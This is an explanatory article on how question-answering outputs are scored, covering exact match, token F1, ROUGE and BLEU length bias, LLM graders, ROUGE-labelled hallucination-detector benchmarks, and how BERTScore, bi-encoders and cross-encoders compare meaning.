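Humans rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers, and 47 of those contained information that the annotators could not trace to any source. InstructGPT as grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, tested separately, accepted 9. In one case, the model answered a question about the best-actor Oscar in 1975 with a detailed sentence about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. These false acceptances help explain why BEM and InstructGPT both ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot version, while humans ranked them the other way around.

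The systems in both studies date from between 2016 and 2023. Newer models have since replaced InstructGPT, so its 30 false acceptances out of 47 don't show how a current grader would perform. But the overlap formulas haven't changed, and a newer test found the same weakness in them. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on 1,288 answers from eight open models. Exact match had an average correlation of 0.22 with those verdicts. F1 reached 0.40 with a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.45 with a more lenient 0.3, while the best of three language models used as graders reached 0.85.

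### Strict matching rarely accepts a wrong answer

Most of the errors of exact match are false rejections. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) measured both false rejections and false acceptances on EVOUNA, their collection of human verdicts on answers from five systems. The questions were 3,020 from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They used exact match for the one system that gave short answers. For the other four, which were chatbots or general language models, they accepted any reply that contained a reference answer word for word.

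In all ten combinations of system and question set, at least 96% of the answers that this rule accepted were correct, but it accepted only 76–91% of the correct answers. On Natural Questions, it rejected about 20% of the correct answers (14.7% of all answers) and accepted about 4% of the wrong ones (1.1% of all answers). GPT-3.5 as grader made nearly as many false rejections (14.3% of all answers) and three times as many false acceptances (3.3%).

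This result does not apply to every overlap score, because the rule accepts only answers that contain the whole reference. If the reference is "7 November 1867", WRONG YEAR fails the rule, but a lenient F1 cut-off would accept it, since its token F1 against the full-sentence reference is 0.90. NEGATED contains the date and would pass the rule, and Wang and colleagues list negated references among the rule's mistakes. They also instructed annotators to judge only the direct answer and ignore any explanation after it. This kept the number of false acceptances down, because a falsehood like the one in ADDED CLAIM did not count against an answer.

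Two newer tests also found that graders nearly always accept exact matches. In *SanSi* (2026), the grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked all 9,144 exact matches correct. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) covers 171,228 answers. Its grader rejected no exact matches and accepted 32.0% of the answers without one. However, both graders were shown the reference, and a copy of the reference looks right to such a grader even when the reference is false. The tests confirm that exact match errs on the strict side, but they can't show that the accepted answers are true.

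### How errors average out across a system

Strictness does little harm to a ranking if it affects every system equally. Let *a* be the share of a system's answers that are correct, *f* the share of correct answers that the metric rejects, and *g* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

score = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × g

If two systems have the same *f* and *g*, the gap between their scores is:

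(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − f − g)

The metric shrinks the true gap between systems but keeps their order, provided that *f* and *g* add up to less than 1. Suppose three systems answer 100 questions each, and the metric accepts 10% of each system's wrong answers. It rejects 20% of the correct answers from systems A and B, which write tersely, and 60% of those from system C, which writes full sentences.

| System | Correct answers | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Score | Mistaken verdicts |
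|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, terse | 80 | 64 | 2 | 66 | 18 |
| B, terse | 70 | 56 | 3 | 59 | 17 |
| C, full sentences | 90 | 36 | 1 | 37 | 55 |

The metric ranks A and B in the right order, though with a gap of 7 points instead of the true 10, but it ranks C, the best of the three, last. A larger test would reduce the effect of chance, but C would still score about 37% on 10,000 questions because the same scoring error would recur.

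Real systems have been compared in the same way as A and B. Bulian and colleagues scored BiDAF, XLNet and Luke first with all available references and then with only one. The systems' F1 scores fell by 7.5, 7.5 and 7.7 points, respectively. All three copy their answers from the passage, so the stricter test lowered their scores almost equally and didn't change their ranking.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had nine models answer 400 TriviaQA questions and counted a reply as correct if it contained a reference answer. On single answers, this rule agreed only moderately with human graders, scoring 64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The humans scored 96 against their own majority verdict. Yet the rule ranked the nine models almost exactly as the humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Thakur and colleagues compare such a metric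 to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the students correctly.

CUS-QA, the test set about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, provides the best evidence in favour of BLEU and ROUGE. Libovický and colleagues compared five models' average scores on text questions with the share of answers that humans judged correct. Pearson's correlation was 0.88 for BLEU, 0.92 for ROUGE-L and 0.93 for chrF, which counts runs of characters instead of words. All three did better than BERTScore, a semantic similarity score, at 0.86. The researchers attributed this to the many names in the answers. Most of the reference answers are short noun phrases, and names are hard to paraphrase.

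The conditions also favoured averaging, because all five models received the same instructions and the best one often led the others by 15–20 points, a gap that even a crude metric can detect. The results were weaker by rank, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73 for BLEU and 0.82 for BERTScore. With only five models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers a perfect Spearman correlation to 0.9, so small differences between metrics mean little here. On single answers, even chrF correlated with human verdicts at only 0.59.

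### When one system writes in a different style

InstructGPT is a real example of system C. In the results of Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match accepted between 69% and 78% of the correct answers from each of the ten retrieval systems, but only 45% of InstructGPT's correct few-shot answers and 18% of its correct zero-shot answers. Removing the two InstructGPT entries raises Kendall's τ from 0.23 to about 0.65 for exact match and from 0.37 to above 0.8 for F1. The overlap scores ranked the ten similar retrieval systems fairly well but failed on the two InstructGPT entries, whose answers were written differently.

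The collection of Wang and colleagues contains a milder case. On Natural Questions, their matching rule scored the retrieval system slightly above ChatGPT-3.5, at 59.2% against 57.9%, but human judges scored it lower, at 68.9% against 73.0%. On TriviaQA, where the rule missed about the same share of correct answers from every system, it ranked the systems in the same order as the human judges did.

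The mismatch can be just as large for newer models. Ho and colleagues tested two of them on Quoref, a reading test in which most answers are names. Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9% on exact match and Qwen 2 7B scored 33.7%. Qwen also had the higher F1 score, 46.6 to 31.1. But the grader that agreed best with humans marked 81.2% of Mixtral's answers correct and 61.1% of Qwen's, and the other two graders also rated Mixtral higher.

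Answer style can change a score even when the model stays the same. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, with three different answering prompts. The model's average F1 was 18.7, 36.1 or 52.9, depending on the prompt. The paper attributes the whole 34-point range to wordiness. It gives the example of "The country is Sweden", which scores 0.40 against the reference "Sweden", or 0.50 if the scoring program removes "The" first. A different prompt might also change which facts a model recalls, so style may not explain the whole range.

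When Libovický and colleagues reworded their English prompts for questions about Czechia, Llama 3.3's chrF overlap scores averaged 30.3, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A language model's verdicts on the same answers varied much less, averaging 58.7 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The researchers noticed that more colloquial prompts changed the style of the answers but rarely the facts.

Such shifts can reverse the result of an experiment. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, models answered questions using retrieved passages. As the number of varied passages grew, a language model grader judged more answers correct, but exact match and F1 declined. The answers had become longer, and the models whose answers lengthened most also had the largest drops in exact match. Token recall, which ignores extra words, closely tracked the grader's judgments, partly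 because the grader was instructed to accept any answer that contained the reference.

One remedy is to shorten the answers before scoring them. *Cognition on Graph* (2026) used a language model to extract a short final answer from each response, given the question but not the reference, and calculated F1 on the extracted answer. Averaged over seven question sets, these F1 scores and a language model's grades of the full responses ranked the same system first but different systems second. Extraction removes the words around an answer, but it does not help when the answer and the reference express the same fact differently. For example, "0.5–1.4 m" still scores zero against "50–140 cm".

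## Why do overlap scores mislead on long answers?

InstructGPT's wordy answers scored badly partly because the F1 formula penalises every word that doesn't match the reference, even if it is true. Suppose a correct answer of n words contains all m words of the reference in the right order. The longest common subsequence is then the whole reference, so recall is 1 and precision is m/n. The formula gives:

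ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × (m/n) / (1 + m/n) = 2m / (m + n)

No answer of that length can score higher, and the score depends only on the two lengths. Token F1 has the same ceiling.

With a cut-off of t, setting 2m / (m + n) ≥ t and solving for n gives the length of the longest answer that can pass:

n ≤ m × (2/t − 1)

At 0.3, a common cut-off, the limit is about 5.7 times the length of the reference.

| Words in the reference | Longest answer that can pass at 0.5 | At 0.3 | At 0.1 |
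|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 words | 5 words | 19 words |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 38 |
| 4 | 12 | 22 | 76 |
| 10 | 30 | 56 | 190 |

With the four-word reference "Warsaw, 7 November 1867", a correct answer fails once it reaches 23 words. For example, "Marie Curie, the physicist who won two Nobel Prizes, was born in Warsaw, then part of the Russian Empire, on 7 November 1867" is entirely true but scores 8/27, or 0.296. The wrong answer "Warsaw, 7 November 1876" scores 0.75.

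*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from its data. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813", so this correct twelve-word answer scores 2/13, or 0.15. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model wrongly answered "23 episodes", which scores 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes".

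BLEU falls even faster, because matches on longer n-grams become even rarer as the answer grows. If the four reference words appear consecutively and in order in a 23-word answer, the precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 4/23, 3/22, 2/21 and 1/20, and BLEU-4 is 0.10.

### Long references reverse the effect

When the reference is a paragraph, extra words can raise the score. Write L for the length of the common subsequence, so that F1 is 2L / (m + n). Now add k words to the answer, of which j extend the common subsequence. The new score is 2(L + j) / (m + n + k), and it is higher than the old one whenever:

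j/k > L / (m + n)

Adding words to an answer raises its overlap F1 score when the share of new words that extend the match with the reference is more than half the current score. If the answer already contains all of a short reference, no new word can extend the match, so each one lowers the score. If the reference is a paragraph, words such as "the", "of" and "is" keep matching. At a score of 0.24, adding text raises the score as long as about one new word in eight extends the match.

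Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, tested how answer length affects ROUGE-L on ELI5, a set of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their system's answers averaged 187 tokens and scored 24.4 out of 100. Keeping only the first half of each answer lowered the score to 23.4, and keeping only the first tenth lowered it to 17.4. Repeating that first tenth until it reached the original length raised the score only to 18.2, so most of the gain from length came from new words.

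Overlap scores can thus favor short or long answers, depending on the length of the reference. A wordy model loses points on a trivia test with two-word references but can gain points on a test with paragraph-long references, even if it is equally accurate on both.

### Copied questions and human answers on ELI5

The systems in this 2021 study are obsolete, but the scoring formula is still in use. Krishna and colleagues tested whether ROUGE-L scores on ELI5 reflected answer quality by scoring answers they knew to be useless. One method copied the question five times, and another picked a random training answer written for a different question. They also scored real human answers by comparing the longest of the roughly 12 answers to each question with the rest.

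| Answer | ROUGE-L on the validation set |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system that looked up documents | 16.1 |
| Random answer to a different question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems, probably because the question shares names and terms with the answers. On the separate test set, the copied question scored 16.9, above RAG at 14.1 but slightly below BART + DPR at 17.4.

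For a question about shielding electronics from solar flares, a random answer about "fast lanes" scored 19.4, while a human answer that explained how to seal a metal container scored 18.6.

Volunteers then compared the new system's answers with the longest human ones. They preferred the human answer in 68% of 203 ratings and the system's in 14%, and the rest were ties. ROUGE-L had ranked the system's answers higher. In 86 ratings of which answer was more factually correct and sensible, the volunteers chose the human answer 76% of the time and the system's 2%. The result on correctness deserves less weight, because most of the volunteers were computer science students who said they often didn't know the subject.

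The human answers were at some disadvantage in the ROUGE-L comparison. Each had one fewer reference than the system's answers, since the researchers could not compare an answer with itself. Reddit users can also read earlier replies before they write, and may avoid repeating them. When Krishna and colleagues took the best match between any two human answers to a question, the score rose to 26.2, slightly above their system. So the system's 3.2-point lead over human writers comes partly from the set-up. But human answers would have scored far higher than the system's on a useful metric, and the whole range from a copied question to the best human match is only 6.2 points.

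The KILT leaderboard for this task also had a combined score that counted ROUGE-L only when the system's top retrieved document was the right one. The new system led on that score too. But when the researchers replaced its retrieved documents with random Wikipedia paragraphs, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers only slightly preferred the answers written with the retrieved documents. The system's combined score therefore depended on finding documents that made almost no difference to its answers.

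### Hallucination detectors tested with ROUGE labels

Length bias can also distort research that uses overlap scores only as a tool. A *hallucination* is a fluent but false statement by a language model, and a *hallucination detector* estimates whether an answer is a hallucination without comparing it to a reference. Many detectors measure signs of the model's uncertainty. *Perplexity* is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words it wrote. *Semantic entropy* is high when the model's answers to the same question, sampled several times, differ in meaning. *Eigenscore* measures how much the model's internal states vary across such samples.

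To test a hallucination detector, researchers must know which answers are false. Many have labelled an answer a hallucination whenever its ROUGE-L score fell below a cut-off. Janiak and colleagues repeated such tests with two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and one from GPT-4o-mini, which they prompted to grade the answers. They tested answers from two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

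Without worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. ROUGE-L therefore rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge labelled correct. The prompt had asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often did not keep their answers brief.

The detectors' results also changed. The table shows their AUROC for separating hallucinations from correct answers on NQ-Open, without worked examples. The top row uses only the length of the answer as a detector.

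| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |

Counting words looks like the best detector in the table for both models when the labels come from ROUGE, but semantic entropy does best with the judge's labels. Choosing a detector from the ROUGE columns would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

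The study's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity on Mistral's answers. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, and Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower number. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that guessing scores. Perplexity's margin over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

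This is the worst case among the published detectors, and the effect varied considerably. Averaged over the three question sets, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral but rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760. Adding five short worked examples to the prompt also brought the ROUGE-L and judge labels closer together. With these examples, ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open and the judge accepted 35.8%, compared with 28.1% and 29.2% for Llama. The examples probably shortened the answers, as with InstructGPT.

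### Label errors that favour a detector

Bad labels do not usually make a detector look good. Suppose that a share α of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, that a share β of those labelled wrong are really correct, and that these errors have nothing to do with the detector's score. Then:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.45, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.65. Random label errors move every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5 but preserve the ranking of detectors, much as equal error rates preserved the ranking of question-answering systems.

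Mistral's detectors, by contrast, scored higher with the ROUGE labels than with the more careful ones. Random errors in the ROUGE labels can't explain this. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that the evaluation result is biased whenever the labels' errors and the detector's scores depend on the same thing. They call this *mutual bias*, and their main example is answer length.

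One of the tested detectors multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token in its answer, and treats a low product as a sign of error. Each factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. At a probability of 0.9 per token, an answer of four tokens gets 0.66 and an answer of 23 tokens gets 0.09, so the detector flags only the longer one. If the reference is short, ROUGE-L also marks the longer answer wrong. The evaluation then counts the flag as a correct detection, although the answer may be true.

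Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors on four models and four question sets, with labels from seven scoring methods. Answer length, used as a detector, did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from overlap or semantic similarity scores, but ranked last when language models judged the answers. Four people also rated each of 450 answers. The language model judges and AlignScore, a model trained to compare a text with its source, agreed best with these ratings. ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains every reference word in order, was next.

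That rule doesn't penalize length, but Santilli and colleagues point out that a model could exploit it by listing several answers, one of which is right. The rule would also accept NEGATED. Adjusting the F1 cut-off is not a general solution either. Several of the papers they list used a cut-off of 0.5, which rejects a correct answer once it reaches 13 words if the reference has four. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off differed between question sets and depended on how wordy the answers were.

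A judge's labels can be biased in the same way. If one language model supplies both the labels and the uncertainty estimate, the errors in the two may coincide. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human ratings before using it on a new task.

Length is also a real but weak sign that an answer is wrong. With the judge's labels in the NQ-Open tests, it still had an AUROC above 0.6, because wrong answers tended to be longer. Janiak and colleagues also had Mistral answer the same questions at different lengths. Its accuracy was 69.7% when they asked for the briefest possible answer, 63.4% with no instruction about length, and 60.4% when they asked for a detailed one. The paper's main text describes length as a contributing cause of hallucination, but an appendix says that it is not a direct cause and that other factors may produce both. In either case, some of a detector's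 link with length is legitimate, but ROUGE labels exaggerate how useful length is.

### Repeating the same answer

To show how much length alone could do, Janiak and colleagues took Mistral's answers and repeated the sentences in them. The facts stayed the same, so a sound test of a detector should not have become easier. These are the detector's AUROC values:

| Question set | Original answers | Repeated once | Twice | Four times |
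|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repetition lowers ROUGE scores when references are short, although the paper's description of these results, that repetition can manipulate the scores, could suggest that it raises them. The answer "She was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867" has nine words and scores 8/13, or 0.62, against "Warsaw, 7 November 1867". Repeating the statement so that it appears twice lowers the score to 0.36. If it appears three times, the score is 0.26, which is low enough for ROUGE-L to label the true statement a hallucination.

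As the repetitions increase, only the shortest correct answers still score above 0.3, so the label "correct" comes to mean "correct and very short". That is easier to predict from length, which probably explains the rise in AUROC. Janiak and colleagues do not name the detector in this experiment, although its starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those for perplexity, so the result may not hold for detectors that depend less on length.

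### The 200 answers that people rated

Janiak and colleagues justify the judge's labels with a human study. Three annotators rated 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The judge's agreement with them was 0.723 and ROUGE-L's was 0.142, on what appears to be Cohen's kappa. The published rates fit the following counts, with "flagged" meaning labelled a hallucination:

| Source of the label | Flagged, and really wrong | Flagged, but correct | Wrong, but not flagged | Correct, and not flagged |
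|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L at 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 3 | 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 | 24 | 3 | 106 |

ROUGE-L and the judge each caught 67 of the 70 hallucinations, a recall of 0.957. Precision, the share of flagged answers that were actually wrong, was 0.401 for ROUGE-L and 0.736 for the judge. ROUGE-L did worse in this sample because it rejected more correct answers.

The first version of *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations, but its numbers show the reverse. The conference version, published three months later with the same numbers, corrects one such passage but leaves another in place.

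The researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the agreement figures do not describe ordinary data. The sample's share of correct answers also looks unusually high. By the counts above, the annotators considered 65% of the answers correct and the judge accepted 54.5%, whereas on the full question set the judge accepted only 39.0%, or 35.8% with worked examples in the prompt. Disputed cases are hard for at least one of the two methods, so both would probably agree better with people on a random sample, and the gap between them would probably be smaller. The sample is good evidence that ROUGE-L is usually wrong when the two disagree, but it doesn't show how often they disagree in ordinary data.

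On the full data, ROUGE-L did better than the human study suggests. Janiak and colleagues compared five metrics with the judge's labels and averaged the results over the three question sets. Without worked examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L had an AUROC of 0.878 on Llama's answers and 0.825 on Mistral's. BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, had 0.769 and 0.730, and BLEU had 0.624 and 0.682. The other two metrics, which are models trained to assess factual consistency or similar qualities, also scored lower than ROUGE-L. With worked examples, one of them scored slightly higher than ROUGE-L on Llama's answers, at 0.933 to 0.921.

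These results measure agreement with a judge, not with people, and ROUGE-L may have done better because wrong answers tended to be longer. But the results show that much of the error came from the cut-off. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, shows that ROUGE-L usually scored the answers the judge accepted higher than those it rejected. A cut-off of 0.3 still classed most of Mistral's correct answers as wrong.

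### Real answers, random answers and rankings

An overlap score may also reflect an answer's topic without distinguishing the better of two models. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, tested these two properties separately on questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The questions ask for opinions and experiences, and the models had to answer in under 50 words, so the study tests open-ended answers more than long or factual ones. It is still relevant because such questions, like those in ELI5, have many acceptable answers with few words in common.

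Krishnappa and colleagues had five open models of 7 to 10 billion parameters answer 11,528 questions from September 2025, after the models' training had ended. They compared each answer with every direct human reply to the question, typically 14, and kept the highest BLEU or ROUGE score. For a baseline, they shuffled each model's answers so that every question got an answer meant for a different question.

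| Model | Average words per answer | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 10B | 15.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.9 | 22.1 | 21.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 21.7 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 22.0 | 17.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 21.1 | 16.7 |
| Shuffled answers, average | | 16.6 | 12.3 |

Every model's real answers scored higher than its shuffled ones on every version of BLEU and ROUGE. On ELI5, Krishna and colleagues had found that random human answers scored as well as RAG's relevant ones. Those answers came from different sources, so style and length could make up for the wrong topic. Shuffling a single model's answers keeps style and length the same, so the gap must come from the content.

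The gaps between models were much smaller. Krishnappa and colleagues measured them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On BLEU-1, every gap was below 0.14, which is negligible. On ROUGE-L, the largest gap was 0.40, between Falcon and Granite. The ranking also changed with the metric, with Qwen leading on BLEU-4 and Falcon on ROUGE-L.

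Even the clearer ROUGE-L ranking may be a poor guide to quality. The two models with the shortest answers came first and the two with the longest came last. The human replies had a median of 17 words, so answers of about 30 words lost precision, as the length formula predicts. Krishnappa and colleagues showed a length effect directly for BERTScore precision, where the largest gap between models fell from 0.63 to 0.09 once they controlled for answer length. Cosine similarity, a measure of closeness in meaning, separated real answers from shuffled ones very well, with a d of about 2, but it separated no two models by as much as 0.1.

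Krishnappa and colleagues conclude that metrics which are good at recognising relevant answers are poor at ranking models. But the five models may have been about equally good, since three language model judges also scored real answers much higher than shuffled ones and separated the models only weakly. Deciding between these explanations would require testing models that people had already found to differ in quality, like those Libovický and colleagues used in CUS-QA, where overlap scores followed the human ranking fairly well.

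## How do bi-encoders, BERTScore and cross-encoders compare meaning?

Overlap scores count only matching words, so "physician" gets no credit when the reference has "doctor". A *semantic similarity score* instead uses a trained model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. Bi-encoders, BERTScore and cross-encoders all use the same kind of model, but they differ in when they bring the two texts together. A bi-encoder reduces each text to a single list of numbers, then compares the two lists. BERTScore keeps a list of numbers for every word and compares individual words across the texts. A cross-encoder processes both texts together from the start.

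### How a word gets an embedding

An *embedding* is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word or a text. Older methods gave every word one fixed vector, so all the senses of an ambiguous word had to share it, as Ethayarajh points out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019). Newer models compute a *contextual embedding*, which depends on the rest of the text. For example, they can give "1867" different vectors in "born in Warsaw in 1867", where it is a year, and "a print run of 1867 copies", where it is a quantity.

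These models are usually *transformers*, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. At this stage, "1867" has the same vector in every text. The model then adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because the next calculation would otherwise ignore word order.

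Context enters through *attention*. From each token's vector, the model computes three new ones, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. A function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to 1. The updated vector is the weighted sum of all the values:

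weight of token j for token i = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

new vector of token i = Σ (weight of token j × vⱼ)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key, and dividing by √d keeps the products from growing too large. If the weight from "1867" to "born" is large, the value vector of "born" contributes heavily to the new vector for "1867". The model runs several such calculations in parallel, processes each resulting vector further, and repeats these steps in the next layer.

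What the vectors capture depends on how the model was trained. Most of the scores here build on BERT or a close relative. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took text from books and Wikipedia, selected 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Training shapes these vectors to help predict which words fit a gap. Since "1867" and "1876" fit most of the same gaps, their vectors are probably close.

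### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The numerator is the dot product. Dividing by the two lengths means that only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The following vectors are invented, with three numbers each:

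| Token | Invented vector |
|---|---|
| Warsaw | (1, 0, 0) |
| Poland | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| 1867 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| 1876 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the dot product. For the two years, it is 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. "Warsaw" and "Poland" have a cosine of 0.80, and "Warsaw" and "1867" have a cosine of 0. The years have similar vectors here on the assumption that they occur in similar contexts. The example is also simplified, because a real model would give "Warsaw" a slightly different vector in each text.

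A cosine of 0.6 can mean a close match in one model and no relation in another, so cosines can't be read as percentages of shared meaning. Ethayarajh examined three models and found that in almost every layer, even unrelated words had vectors pointing in similar directions. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, two random words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

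### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the precision and recall of the overlap scores but replaced exact matches with cosines. BERTScore computes a contextual embedding for every token in both texts, finds each token's closest counterpart in the other text, and averages the cosines:

R = average over reference tokens of the highest cosine with any candidate token

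P = average over candidate tokens of the highest cosine with any reference token

F1 combines the two in the same way as token F1.

Suppose the reference is "Warsaw 1867" and the candidate is "Warsaw Poland 1876". With the invented vectors, the matches are:

| Used for | Token | Closest counterpart | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Warsaw | Warsaw | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1867 | 1876 | 0.96 |
| Precision | Warsaw | Warsaw | 1.00 |
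| Precision | Poland | Warsaw | 0.80 |
| Precision | 1876 | 1867 | 0.96 |

Recall is 0.98, precision is 0.92 and F1 is 0.95, compared with an F1 of 0.97 if the year were right. Token F1, which counts only exact matches, would be 0.80 with the right year and 0.40 with the wrong one. Soft matching gives "1876" credit for "1867", just as it gives "physician" credit for "doctor".

BERTScore has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping, because two tokens can match the same counterpart, as "Warsaw" and "Poland" do here. The matching also ignores word order, which affects the score only through the embeddings.

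Rare words can count for more. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weight called *inverse document frequency*, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(references that contain w / all references)

In the invented test set of 1,000 birth sentences that illustrated the NIST weights, "was" gets a weight of 0 and "1867" a weight of 6.9, ignoring a small correction for unseen words. BERTScore uses these weights to average the cosines. The weighting helps little because the cosine for "1867" is already high. Even if "1867" had all the weight in the example, recall would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96.

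Because of the narrow cone, raw BERTScores are bunched near the top of the scale. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences for each language and model, averaged the scores of these unrelated pairs to get a baseline b, and rescaled:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Rescaling lowered the average F1 for LightConv, a German-to-English translation system, from 0.943 to 0.664. The two figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, so a raw score of 0.83 meant no more similarity than chance. Rescaling doesn't change the order of scores, so it cannot make BERTScore better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

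The choice of layer does affect the order. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer for each model by comparing scores with human ratings of translations from 2016, and the middle and upper-middle layers generally did best. For RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, they chose layer 17. A published BERTScore is hard to interpret if you don't know the model, the layer and whether the score was rescaled. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does poorly on factual errors, such as "Tuesday" in place of "Monday".

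### Bi-encoders

A bi-encoder goes further and compresses each text into a single vector. In the standard design, from *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019), the same model processes each text separately, then *pools* its token vectors, normally by averaging them. The score is the cosine between the two pooled vectors.

In the invented example, the reference "Warsaw 1867" has the average (0.5, 0.4, 0.3). The two candidates compare with it as follows:

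| Candidate | Average vector | Cosine with the reference | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Poland 1867 | (0.60, 0.47, 0.20) | 0.984 | 0.966 |
| Warsaw Poland 1876 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.27) | 0.993 | 0.949 |

With pooled vectors, the wrong answer scores slightly higher than the right one. Adding "Poland" shifts the average towards the second number, and the wrong year happens to shift it back. Real vectors have far more dimensions and would seldom cancel this closely. But averaging discards which token contributed what, so differences between two texts can still offset each other.

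Averaging BERT's vectors without further training works badly. Reimers and Gurevych compared the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings on seven test sets and found an average correlation of 0.55, lower than the 0.61 for averages of older, fixed word vectors. After they trained the smaller BERT model on labelled sentence pairs, the correlation rose to 0.75. Such training adjusts the token vectors so that their average is useful for comparison. It can make a changed word stand out more in the average, but only if the training examples include pairs where such a change matters.

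### Cross-encoders

A cross-encoder processes the two texts together instead of producing a separate vector for each. Devlin and colleagues built BERT to accept a pair of texts as one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the texts. Attention runs across the whole sequence, so every token in the candidate can draw on every token in the reference, and vice versa. After the last layer, a small additional calculation turns the start marker's vector into a score. Models that test for entailment usually use this design.

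*Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAS, which scores answers with a cross-encoder. If the reference has "1867" and the candidate has "1876", the model can compare the two years directly in any of its 24 layers. A bi-encoder computes the reference's vector without using the candidate, so that vector must preserve every detail a candidate might get wrong. BERTScore keeps a vector for each token instead of averaging them, but it also processes the two answers separately, so the vector for "1876" contains no information about the year in the reference.

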